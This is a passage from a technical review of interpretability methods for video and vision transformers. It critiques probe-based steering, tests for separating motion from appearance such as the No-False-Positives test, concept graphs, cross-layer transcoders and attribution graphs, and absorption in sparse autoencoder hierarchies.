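Alam then used the layer 5 probe's weight vector *w*, scaled to length one, as a CAV for "physically impossible" and added it, multiplied by a strength *α*, to every token. At *α* = 5, the probe's average probability for "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1. At *α* = −5, it fell to about 0. Alam concludes that VideoMAE's physical reasoning can be steered directly.

The experiment doesn't support this, because the probe that measured the effect was the one that supplied the vector. Adding the same vector to every token adds it to their average *f* as well, so the probe's score becomes

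$$w\cdot\left(f+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)+b=w\cdot f+b+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

The score must rise with *α*, whatever *w* represents. A vector fitted to random labels would pass the same test.

Alam also injected the vector at each layer in turn. Injections at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's classification for a quarter of the videos, while those at layers 6 to 11 changed none, which Alam interprets as locating the physics representation. But the probe reads layer 5, so injections at later layers cannot affect it. The result for layers 0 to 4 is more informative because the vector had to remain detectable after further processing, although the additive connections between layers would carry part of any vector forward.

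A better test would measure the effect on the network's output. VideoMAE's decoder restores hidden patches, so one could shift the activations towards "impossible" and check whether a ball in the restored frames vanishes or passes through a wall. This result would count only if adding random vectors of the same length produced it less often, since any large shift can damage the picture.

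## Telling motion from appearance

A probe may decode "moving left" from a layer that does not encode motion. A ball moving left appears at one position and then another, so a layer that encodes only positions can already separate leftward clips from rightward ones. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) calls this the coupling problem. Motion always changes how single frames look, so any feature that seems to encode motion can also be explained in terms of static features.

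Suppose a layer has a feature that outputs 1 when a ball is on the left of the current frame and 0 otherwise. A classifier that subtracts the feature's value in the first frame from its value in the last gets 1 for a ball that moves from right to left, −1 for one that moves from left to right and 0 for a still ball, so it recognises direction perfectly. The feature should still be called "ball on the left", because it can be evaluated from one frame and only the classifier compares frames.

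### Pictures from a two-stream network

In *What have we learned from deep representations for action recognition?*, Feichtenhofer, Pinz and colleagues (2018) studied a network that receives motion as a separate input. One stream of layers processes ordinary frames, and the other processes optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between frames. A late convolutional layer combines the two streams.

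The researchers applied feature visualisation to both inputs at once, with a penalty on rough inputs. For an input *u*, the penalty adds up

$$\kappa\bigl((\nabla_x u)^2+(\nabla_y u)^2\bigr)+\chi(\nabla_t u)^2$$

over all positions and times, where the ∇ terms are differences between neighbouring values across, down and over time. A large *χ* forces the synthetic motion to change slowly, and *χ* = 0 lets it change freely.

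One unit produced coloured blobs in the frame input and circular regions moving in straight lines in the flow input, which is consistent with billiard balls. With *χ* = 0, its flow input showed motion bursting outwards, as when the white ball hits the others. A unit in an earlier layer kept producing blobs that moved upwards, at whatever speed the penalty allowed, and the researchers concluded that the network detects direction regardless of speed. The pictures also showed that the output for "applying lipstick" responded to moving eyes, apparently because eyes happen to stay still in the dataset's clips of people applying eye make-up.

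This is reasonable evidence that a single unit can combine appearance with motion. It doesn't resolve the coupling problem, because optical flow already encodes the change between frames. A unit in the motion stream can therefore respond to upward movement without comparing frames, whereas VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 receive only pixels and must make that comparison themselves. The claim about speed also rests on synthetic inputs, which can mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues showed for still images.

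### Shuffled and restyled pairs

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, 2022) measured static and dynamic information inside action-recognition networks that receive only pixels. They made pairs of videos with the same frames in a different order, and pairs with the same movement but different colours and textures. For each channel, they averaged the activation over each clip and correlated the paired clips' averages across many pairs. A channel counts as static if only the shuffled pairs correlate above 0.5, dynamic if only the restyled pairs do, joint if both do and residual if neither does.

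For a whole layer, they convert the average correlations *S* into shares:

$$\text{share}_F=\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}}+e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}+e^{1}}$$

The last term represents a clip compared with itself. Kowal and colleagues describe the shares as percentages of units, but they aren't counts. If the correlations lie between 0 and 1, every share must fall between 15.5 and 42.2 per cent. The table therefore also lists the correlations calculated back from the shares. SlowOnly takes 8 widely spaced frames, and FastOnly takes 32 closely spaced ones. Diving48 is a set of dives that differ by as little as one rotation.

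| Network and training data | Static share | Dynamic share | Correlation after shuffling | Correlation after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| SlowOnly, Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something V2 | 30.7% | 28.2% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| FastOnly, Kinetics-400 | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FastOnly, Diving48 | 27.3% | 23.8% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
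| FastOnly, Something-Something V2 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 0.25 | 0.61 |

After training on Kinetics-400, SlowOnly's last layer is hardly sensitive to frame order. Diving48 was meant to be unsolvable from static cues, but networks trained on it were still biased towards static information. Training networks on shuffled frames also reduced accuracy less on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 than on Something-Something V2.

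Early layers were biased towards static information in every network, and most networks encoded more dynamic information in deeper layers. In two transformers, the share of dynamic information rose until about halfway through the layers, then levelled off or fell slightly. An extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), adds that most networks reached their final balance of static and dynamic information in the first half of training.

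The dynamic label is fairly good evidence of a temporal feature. A feature that depends only on the current frame has the same average over a clip regardless of frame order, so shuffling shouldn't affect it. The joint label is much weaker evidence. A channel that detects the outline of a hand would pass both comparisons because shuffling and restyling leave the outline largely intact, so it would be labelled joint without encoding any motion. The extended version acknowledges that shape confounds the two factors, since seeing an object move also reveals its boundary.

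### Shuffling and reversing frames

A simpler experiment changes the order of the frames and measures how much a network's accuracy falls. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) reports that order was critical for recognising actions in Something-Something but mattered little for YouTube clips. *VidConv* (2022) compares five networks and finds a similar difference between datasets. On Kinetics-400, reversing the frames barely lowered accuracy, and randomly shuffling them lowered it by about 3 per cent for two networks and almost nothing for the transformer TimeSformer. Both changes lowered accuracy more on Something-Something V2.

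*Only Time Can Tell* (2019) points out that shuffling a clip's frames replaces its true temporal information with random temporal information, which viewers still try to see as movement. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from false motion. The paper proposes identifying truly temporal actions by how much worse people recognise them after shuffling.

Reversal avoids the jumps, and it predicts a specific error: "pushing left" should become "pulling right". Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, trained the same kind of attention-based classifier on four frozen encoders and then reversed the test clips. They scored each encoder by

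$$r_{\text{sem}}\times(1-\cos_{\text{rev}})$$

where *r*_sem is the share of changed predictions that landed on an opposite action and cos_rev is the similarity between the representations of the original and reversed clips. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching video with text.

The result shows that V-JEPA's representations make direction easier to recover, but not that any single feature encodes it. The classifier learned from labelled actions, and it could work out direction by subtracting an early "ball on the left" from a late one, as in the example above. Alrasheed and colleagues argue that the encoders must have learned the direction of time before the classifier was added, because they stayed frozen, but this doesn't follow if the classifier could work out direction itself.

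Video language models often make little use of frame order. *ORDO* (2026) reports that shuffling or reversing the frames lowered two base models' scores on TOMATO, a test of motion understanding, by about 9 points, and lowered the scores of versions trained on order-dependent questions by 24 to 30 points. On reversed clips, the trained versions picked the reversed answer, such as "decelerating" for "accelerating", 54.5 and 47.3 per cent of the time, compared with 19.9 and 25.8 per cent for the base models. This is strong evidence that the training made the models use frame order, though it again concerns whole models rather than individual layers.

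Li and colleagues discuss an experiment in which pretraining VideoMAE on shuffled videos did not change a linear probe's accuracy. This could mean that VideoMAE failed to learn temporal concepts, or that it learned some that the chosen task didn't need.

### The No-False-Positives test

Li and colleagues designed a test that static features should fail. Every clip shows one white ball on a plain grey background, so the ball's position determines the whole frame. In each frame they read the activation only at the token that contains the ball's centre. For a direction *w*, this gives a series

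$$\psi(t)=F\bigl(w\cdot r(t)\bigr)$$

where *r*(*t*) is that token's vector. *F* leaves the value unchanged for ordinary directions and applies a shifted ReLU for SAE features. The direction is static if there is a function *G* such that

$$\psi(t)=G(x_t,y_t)$$

in every frame of every clip. The same position must always produce the same activation, whatever the ball does before or after.

A motion concept is a second series, *τ*(*t*), such as the ball's speed in each frame. The test computes the covariance of the two series within a clip of *T* frames:

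$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\psi(t)-\bar\psi\bigr)\bigl(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\bigr)$$

In a single clip, a static feature can easily covary with speed. If the ball accelerates towards the right edge, "ball on the right" rises with its speed. To cancel this out across the stimulus set, Li and colleagues draw the ball's starting position uniformly at random, independently of its movement, from an area that extends beyond each edge of the screen by at least the greatest distance any ball travels. Some balls therefore start off screen, and some never appear. They set *ψ* to 0 while a ball's centre is off screen.

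The proof takes four steps:

1. The deviations of *τ* from its mean add up to zero, so subtracting the mean of *ψ* makes no difference:

$$C=\frac1T\sum_t\psi(t)\bigl(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\bigr)$$

2. Fix the movement and average over all starting positions. The movement determines *τ*, so only *ψ* varies:

$$\mathbb E[C]=\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E[\psi(t)]\bigl(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\bigr)$$

3. For a static feature, the average of *ψ*(*t*) is the same number *μ* in every frame. The movement shifts the range of possible positions, but that range still covers the whole screen evenly, and positions off the screen contribute zero.

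4. Putting *μ* into the sum gives

$$\mathbb E[C]=\frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t\bigl(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\bigr)=0$$

This holds for each movement and so for any mixture of them. If the average covariance over many clips differs reliably from zero, the feature is not static.

### Three frames on a line

A toy version has a screen with positions 1, 2 and 3 and a ball whose speed is 0, 1 and 2 in successive frames. A ball that starts at *x* is therefore at *x*, *x* + 1 and *x* + 3. The mean speed is 1, so the deviations are −1, 0 and 1, and *C* = (*ψ*(3) − *ψ*(1))/3. The ball is equally likely to start at any of the six positions from −2 to 3. While the ball is visible, the static feature outputs its position and the speed feature outputs its speed.

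| Start | Ball's positions | Static feature | Covariance | Speed feature | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
| −1 | −1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −0.33 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 0 | −0.67 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 3, 0, 0 | −1.00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
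| Average | | | 0 | | 0.33 |

The static feature covaries with speed in every row, but the effects cancel exactly across rows. If we included only the balls that start on the screen, the static feature would average −0.67 and look temporal.

Correlation would also give the wrong result, because it divides each row's covariance by the spread of that row's values. This changes how much each row counts, and the static feature's average correlation is 0.12. Li and colleagues show with a two-frame example that the guarantee fails for correlation.

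### What the test flagged

Li and colleagues rendered 3,000 videos of 16 frames and tested five concepts: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, size of acceleration, and direction. They chose the mixture of movements so that these concepts hardly covaried. They counted a direction as temporal if its covariance with at least one concept had a *p*-value below 0.05 divided by the number of directions tested. With five tests per direction, we should expect up to 0.25 false flags per set of directions. The guarantee of no false positives applies only to the long-run average, not to a finite sample.

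They tested the last layer of VideoMAE (with and without further training on Something-Something V2), V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder and TimeSformer. DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, served as a negative control. The third column is the number of SAE features for which the ball clips gave a usable statistic.

| Network | Units flagged | SAE features with a usable statistic | SAE features flagged |
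|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, further trained | 707 of 768 (92%) | 637 of 6,144 | 109 |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 (70%) | 571 of 6,144 | 172 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 294 of 1,024 (29%) | 2,783 of 8,192 | 62 |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 (55%) | 93 of 6,144 | 13 |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 597 of 6,144 | 0 |

A unit flagged by the test may encode mostly appearance, with only a trace of motion. In artificial activations with known contents, the test flagged every direction in which temporal content made up just 0.004 per cent of the squared length. The high percentages therefore don't mean that most of a layer is devoted to motion.

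In V-JEPA 2, the share of flagged units rose from 51 per cent at layer 5 to 84 per cent at layer 11, then fell to 29 per cent at the last layer, layer 23 (counting from 0). A search for motion in V-JEPA 2 should therefore start in the middle layers. In the further-trained VideoMAE, the share kept rising with depth, from 66 to 92 per cent.

Most flags were for acceleration, including 515 of VideoMAE's 540 flagged units. Li and colleagues can't explain this, but they show that the test was less sensitive to acceleration than to the other concepts in the artificial activations, so greater sensitivity is unlikely to be the cause.

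Frame number is another possible cause. A video transformer has information about each token's time step, which a static feature by definition can't depend on. If the average acceleration across the stimulus set differs from frame to frame, a feature that responds only to a ball being visible late in the clip could covary with acceleration. The researchers balanced the five concepts against one another, but they don't report balancing them against time. Testing DINOv2 can't reveal this problem, because the model receives no information about which frame it is processing. One could check for it by turning each frame into a still clip and reading the token at the frame's original time step. This removes the motion but keeps the frame number, so any remaining covariance would not come from motion.

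### What a flag leaves open

The test shows that a feature isn't static, not which motion concept it encodes. A feature flagged for speed may encode something else that varies with speed. Li and colleagues go further and argue that the test can't settle which direction encodes a concept. Suppose a layer stores velocity *v* along direction *d*ᵥ and acceleration *a* along *d*ₐ. For any number *α*,

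$$v\,d_v+a\,d_a=v\,(d_v+\alpha d_a)+(a-\alpha v)\,d_a$$

The activations are identical, but "velocity" has a different direction on the right because the second concept is now *a* − *αv*. The direction that encodes velocity therefore depends on the full list of concepts, which nobody has.

Better stimuli can't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues prove that, with eight time steps, every stimulus set leaves at least one other concept whose average covariance with velocity is at least six sevenths of velocity's own average variance. This holds even among concepts that could each be separated from velocity by a suitable stimulus set.

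The test can also miss temporal features when the signal is too weak or the feature relates nonlinearly to the concept. Direction is a likely example, because Li and colleagues express it as a single angle, which jumps from 180 to −180 degrees partway round the circle. No unit in V-JEPA 2's last layer passed the test for direction, although probes can read direction from that network.

The results cover only the kinds of change shown in the stimuli. Clips of a moving ball can't reveal a feature for gradual brightening or for a hand that moves left. Most SAE features in the table also gave no usable result. New stimuli, such as clips with two balls, could extend the test, but the balls' starting positions would have to be independent. Otherwise, a feature that detects when the balls are close together could be mistaken for a temporal one.

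The proof still holds for tokens that span two frames, as in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, if we define a static feature by the ball's average position within the token. A feature that compares the two frames then counts as temporal, even if it uses no attention between tokens.

### Erasing the flagged features

To test whether the networks use these features, Li and colleagues removed from every token the part in the span of the flagged SAE features' decoder columns and measured accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something V2. For comparison, they erased the same number of features with little covariance, with intermediate covariance, or chosen at random from those not flagged. For TimeSformer, they used 16 flagged features from the second-to-last layer, because its classifier does not use most of the last layer.

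| Network | Nothing erased | Flagged | Intermediate | Low covariance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, further trained | 62.9% | 57.2% | 59.5% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 55.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Only in VideoMAE did erasing the flagged features do the most damage. In V-JEPA 2 it did the least.

A second test used 35 pairs of classes that differ mainly in movement, such as pushing something left to right and pushing it right to left. Erasing the flagged features lowered accuracy in choosing between the two classes by only 1 to 2 points, even though that choice should depend heavily on motion. In V-JEPA 2, erasing random features lowered accuracy slightly more than erasing the flagged ones.

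Single features could still have large effects. When the researchers forced one VideoMAE feature to an extreme value, the prediction switched between "spinning continues" and "spinning quickly stops" in 67 per cent of the clips for that pair. They counted a feature as switching a pair if it switched the prediction in at least half the pair's clips. Across 20 pairs, they found six such cases among VideoMAE's flagged features and none among its low-covariance ones. The counts were five and four for V-JEPA 2, and three and four for TimeSformer.

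Li and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detect motion by combining static features from different frames. DINOv2's respectable results on Something-Something V2 make this plausible because its features are all static. But the erasure may have left most of the motion information in place. It removed at most 62 directions from V-JEPA 2's 1,024 dimensions, and Joseph and colleagues found that the direction of motion alone can occupy up to 80 dimensions near the output. Rerunning the No-False-Positives test on the activations after erasure would show whether any temporal features had survived.

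## Tracing how concepts in one layer are built from earlier ones

Li and colleagues suspect that action classifiers detect motion by combining static features from different frames. If so, finding the features that make up a concept like "moving left" would explain how a network detects it. Researchers call this arrangement a hierarchy, but they also use the word when one concept is a kind of another.

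A hierarchy of composition is one in which a layer computes a concept from different concepts in earlier layers, such as "car" from wheels and windows. This differs from a hierarchy of classification, where every instance of a narrow concept is also an instance of a broader one, as every dog is an animal. A network can have either without the other. It may build "car" from its parts but have no "vehicle" feature that responds to both cars and bicycles. It may also hold "dog" and "animal" in the same layer and compute both directly from fur and legs, so that neither is built from the other. Researchers can show classification by finding that the broad feature is active whenever the narrow one is, but to show composition they have to change the earlier concept and see the later one change.

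The best-known early example of composition is a car detector in InceptionV1 that Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2020. The unit takes its strongest input from units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it in the upper part of its receptive field and inhibit it in the lower part, and wheels do the opposite. The researchers could read this from the weights because single units matched concepts in both layers. But the next layer has no dedicated car unit to trace, because the network spreads "car" over several units that mainly detect dogs.

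### The Visual Concept Connectome

To trace concepts that don't match single units, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis introduced the *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links run from earlier layers to later ones. It covers one class of photographs at a time, such as tow trucks, and needs about 50 images and no concept labels. The method has three steps:

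1. Divide each image into regions by clustering the activations of the highest chosen layer. Then go down a layer and cluster its activations separately within each of those regions, and so on to the lowest layer.
2. Cut out each region, blank everything around it and run it through the network again, so that its activations contain nothing from the surroundings. Average them over positions and group similar regions from all the images with k-means. The centre of each group is a concept.
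3. For each pair of concepts in different layers, measure how consistently the earlier one contributes to the later one.

The third step extends TCAV, which tests a concept's effect on a class score. Let *v* be the CAV of the earlier concept and *q* the centre of the later one. For a region with activation *a* in the earlier layer, the sensitivity is

$$S=-\nabla_a\lVert f(a)-q\rVert\cdot v$$

where *f* is the computation between the two layers. The minus sign, which the published formula leaves out, makes *S* positive when a small push along *v* brings the later activation closer to *q*. The weight of the link is the share of the later concept's regions for which *S* is positive. If a push towards "wheel" brings 45 of 50 "wheel on the road" regions closer to their centre, the weight is 0.9.

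In VGG-16, the graph for "tow truck" shows wheels and patches of asphalt in layer 8 contributing to "wheel on the road" in layer 9. The last layer has one concept for the truck and another for its surroundings, and both strongly affect the output. Two checks support the method. Suppressing the discovered concepts lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, and concepts with stronger paths to the output tended to have higher class scores when shown alone.

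Kowal and colleagues sampled four layers from convolutional networks and transformers, and found that the number of links per concept fell with depth in the convolutional networks but stayed steady in the transformers until the final layer. When they included every layer, the number of concepts for a class peaked at around 20, about 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, usually the object and its background. The final count of two may partly reflect the method, because the rule that chooses the number of regions can't return fewer. Networks trained without labels, or on images with altered textures, had fewer low-level concepts and less composition. The researchers attribute this to training that makes colour and texture unreliable, but that explanation may not apply to VideoMAE, which is trained to restore exact pixel values.

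The graphs also look more like parts and wholes than they otherwise might, because the method places every lower region inside a higher one. The link weights are better evidence of composition because they come from the network's gradients.

For video, the natural replacement for a region is a tubelet, but the mask used to cut one out can itself trigger a motion detector. If the mask follows a ball to the left, for example, its edge moves left too. A mask that stays in place would avoid this but would let in some background.

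### One dictionary for several layers

VCC finds concepts separately in each layer, so a "hand" concept that passes unchanged through six layers appears as six separate concepts. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same problem, and the additive connections in transformers make this repetition likely.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a research note that they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder describes a token in several layers with a single sparse list of features. As *fmxcoders* (2026) defines it, each layer has its own encoder *E* and decoder *D*, but all layers share the list *z*:

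$$z=\mathcal S\Bigl(\sum_{\ell}E_\ell^{\top}x_\ell+b\Bigr),\qquad \hat x_\ell=D_\ell z+b_\ell$$

Here *x*ₗ is the token's vector at layer *ℓ*, the *b* terms are learned offsets, and 𝒮 keeps only a few features active. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over the layers. The lengths of a feature's decoder columns indicate which layers it is present in. But the features draw on all the layers at once, so a crosscoder can't show which earlier features a later one was computed from.

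A transcoder is better suited to this because it imitates a computation. It receives the input of an MLP and predicts the output through a sparse set of features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that transcoders trained on single layers tend to rediscover the same feature in each one. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature read the token at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *a* holds the active features at each layer, the predicted output of the MLP at layer *ℓ* is

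$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\leq\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

"Hand" can then remain one feature, read at layer 4, whose effects extend to layer 12.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to trace how language models reach an answer to a particular prompt. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features, then add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output exactly. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they take on that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is now linear, and each link in the resulting attribution graph has the value

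$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the earlier feature and *w* is the total weight of all direct routes to the later one. The links into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. For example, a feature for "hand gripping a cup" might receive 3 from "hand", 1.5 from "cup" and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is 5, of which a tenth is unexplained.

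In one example, a model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path runs through features that promote that word's first letter in the right position.

The researchers report how much of the computation such graphs capture. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. When it replaced all the MLPs, without error nodes, the most likely next word fragment was the same as the original model's for half of the test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the error was 21.7 per cent with 30 million features. They also give scores for individual graphs:

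| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, example 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement, example 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length, example 2 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. Replacement is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. In the first example, 39 per cent of the influence could not be traced this way, even with the better method. Researchers usually also prune the graph to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the explained behaviour by a further 20 per cent.

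A graph that reproduces a model's outputs may still misrepresent how the model computes them. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and found a correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the graph's predicted influence. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. Merging repeated features can also hide real steps. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version moved all the "Copenhagen" features to layer 1, so it no longer showed this interaction.

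Frozen attention is probably the greatest limitation for video. The graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. In V-JEPA 2, the representation of motion direction depends on attention to nearby tokens. Freezing attention loses little if the heads involved always attend to the same relative positions, but if they follow a moving object, such as a ball, the graph would leave out how the model tracks it.

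### Applications to images and video

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP's image encoder. This encoder has a token for each image patch and a summary token that collects information about the whole image. The table shows accuracy after transcoders replaced the MLPs in one version of the encoder.

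| Dataset | Original | Summary token only, all layers | All tokens, last five layers | All tokens, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.7% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| COCO | 43.1% | 43.4% | 43.1% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 68.9% |

The original MLPs still processed every patch, so the result for the summary token is less impressive than it looks. VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 have no summary token, so the relevant column for them is the last one, where the errors accumulated. The transcoders also showed that each layer's MLP output for a patch came mostly from features read at that same layer, while the output for the summary token drew on many earlier layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues measured the contributions of whole layers and left tracing individual concepts to future work.

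Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, traced named concepts to find how CLIP recognises icons for abstract words, such as a face with fire for "angry". They trained a transcoder for each layer and built a graph for each icon. They then gave the output a credit of 1 and divided it backwards among earlier features in proportion to the positive links. Features for colours and shapes received most of the credit in every layer, but the share going to features for objects, written words and abstract concepts grew gradually with depth. For icons that spelled out the word, CLIP used a separate route from shapes to text.

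The interventions are good evidence that these paths matter. Adding strong noise to the features that carried half the credit cut the probability of the correct word about sevenfold, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect. The feature names are less reliable, because Ding and colleagues let a feature take only labels that a language model had marked as present in the icon. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is therefore called "red" whenever the icon has no circle. This makes each graph easier to read, but it hides polysemantic features and lets a feature's name change between images.

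*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma 3, which takes both images and text as input. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) derives a concept graph of a vision transformer directly from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder, so the graph doesn't depend on any one image. Ameisen and colleagues found such graphs hard to interpret in language models, partly because many of the weights reflect interference between features. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds the connections between a vision transformer's components that matter for recognising a class, but doesn't identify the concepts those connections carry.

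Circuit studies of video networks are rare. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) examines a 12-layer video transformer using pairs of clips that show the same action with different outcomes, for example with or without a strike. The study locates the layers where the two clips' activations diverge, then copies activations from one clip to the other and measures the change in the output. It attributes gathering evidence to attention and combining it to the MLPs. This identifies which kinds of component build the outcome, but not which earlier concepts they build it from.

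### How a general feature goes silent

All these graphs depend on the features in the dictionary, and sparse dictionaries are poor at representing classification. One problem is feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns several narrow features and no general one. Larger dictionaries split concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts.

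Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature exists but has gaps. Suppose a layer stores "animal", "dog" and "cat" along three separate axes. A dog's activation is (1, 1, 0), a cat's is (1, 0, 1), and a horse's is (1, 0, 0) because horses have no axis of their own. A sparse autoencoder with three features could learn the three axes, or it could replace the "dog" column (0, 1, 0) with (1, 1, 0), which means "animal plus dog".

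| Input | Active features with separate columns | Active features with a combined dog column |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | animal, dog | animal-plus-dog |
| Cat | animal, cat | animal, cat |
| Horse | animal | animal |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. If the three animals are equally common, the first uses 1.67 features per input on average and the second 1.33, so training for sparsity favours the second. Its "animal" feature has to stay off for dogs, or the reconstruction would count "animal" twice. The encoder can easily do this with the row (1, −1, 0), which gives 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat or a horse. Someone who looks at the images that activate the feature most will see cats and horses and name it "animal", without noticing that dogs are missing.

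A probe with the weights (1, 0, 0) still detects an animal in all three inputs, so the layer contains this information and the gap is in the dictionary.

### Dictionaries with parents and children

Several designs try to prevent absorption by building classification into the dictionary. The grouped dictionary that Dokme and Vishwanath used for video is a type of Matryoshka autoencoder. Because its first group has to work alone, that group should learn the more general features. A probe given only this group, a fifth of the dictionary, recognised actions with 19.6 per cent accuracy, close to the best result with all the features. The first group therefore holds most of the information about actions that the probe can use, but this doesn't show that the remaining features are narrower versions of those in the first.

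*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) makes the relation between general and specific features explicit by representing "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder for such refinements, which runs only when the general feature is active and adds at most one refinement. "Corgi" can't be active without "dog", so complete absorption is impossible. This design reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 better than a standard autoencoder did. One of the general features it learned was for marriage, with refinements for engagement and divorce.

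However, features that are active together need not be related. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" that was also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The usual test would therefore count political parties as a kind of time. To avoid this, the researchers add a second condition, that the decoder columns of both parent and child must point towards the child concept. They use a probe to find that concept's direction. Their autoencoder switches a child off unless its parent is active, and each level learns to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above. On GPT-2, it found many more pairs that met both conditions than earlier designs did, but some of its pairs still failed the second condition, and many features never became active.

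### The evaluation on images

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six designs on activations from three image encoders. For most designs, they linked two features as parent and child if the parent was nearly always active when the child was. The results for CLIP show how shallow most of the hierarchies were:

| Design | Features in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper |
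|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 0 |

Even the standard autoencoder had sensible groups of related features, but parent and child strengths were rarely consistent, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. If the dog column in the toy layer is (0.6, 1, 0), it absorbs only part of "animal". For an input (1, *s*, 0), the "animal" feature must supply 1 − 0.6*s*. As the evidence for a dog rises from 0.5 to 1, the "animal" feature falls from 0.7 to 0.4, although the input is just as much an animal. Matryoshka designs reduced complete absorption but not this partial kind. The evaluation may also undercount complete absorption, because it never links a parent to a child if the parent is inactive when the child is active.

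The architecture designed by Muchane and colleagues requires parents and children to be active together, and they reliably were, but this didn't make the structure meaningful. The children were often broader than their parents or had no clear interpretation. The researchers suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without them.

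The encoder's training also influenced the classes. In CLIP, one feature for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, presumably because captions use the same word for them. V-JEPA 2 is trained without captions, so its training gives no reason to group swimming with billiards, but its classes may be just as odd in ways that no English word would reveal. Zhang and colleagues add a geometric reason for caution. If some other animals lie between different kinds of dog in a layer's activations, no combination of ReLU features can cover all the dogs and exclude those animals, however large the dictionary.

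### Carrying a name to the next layer

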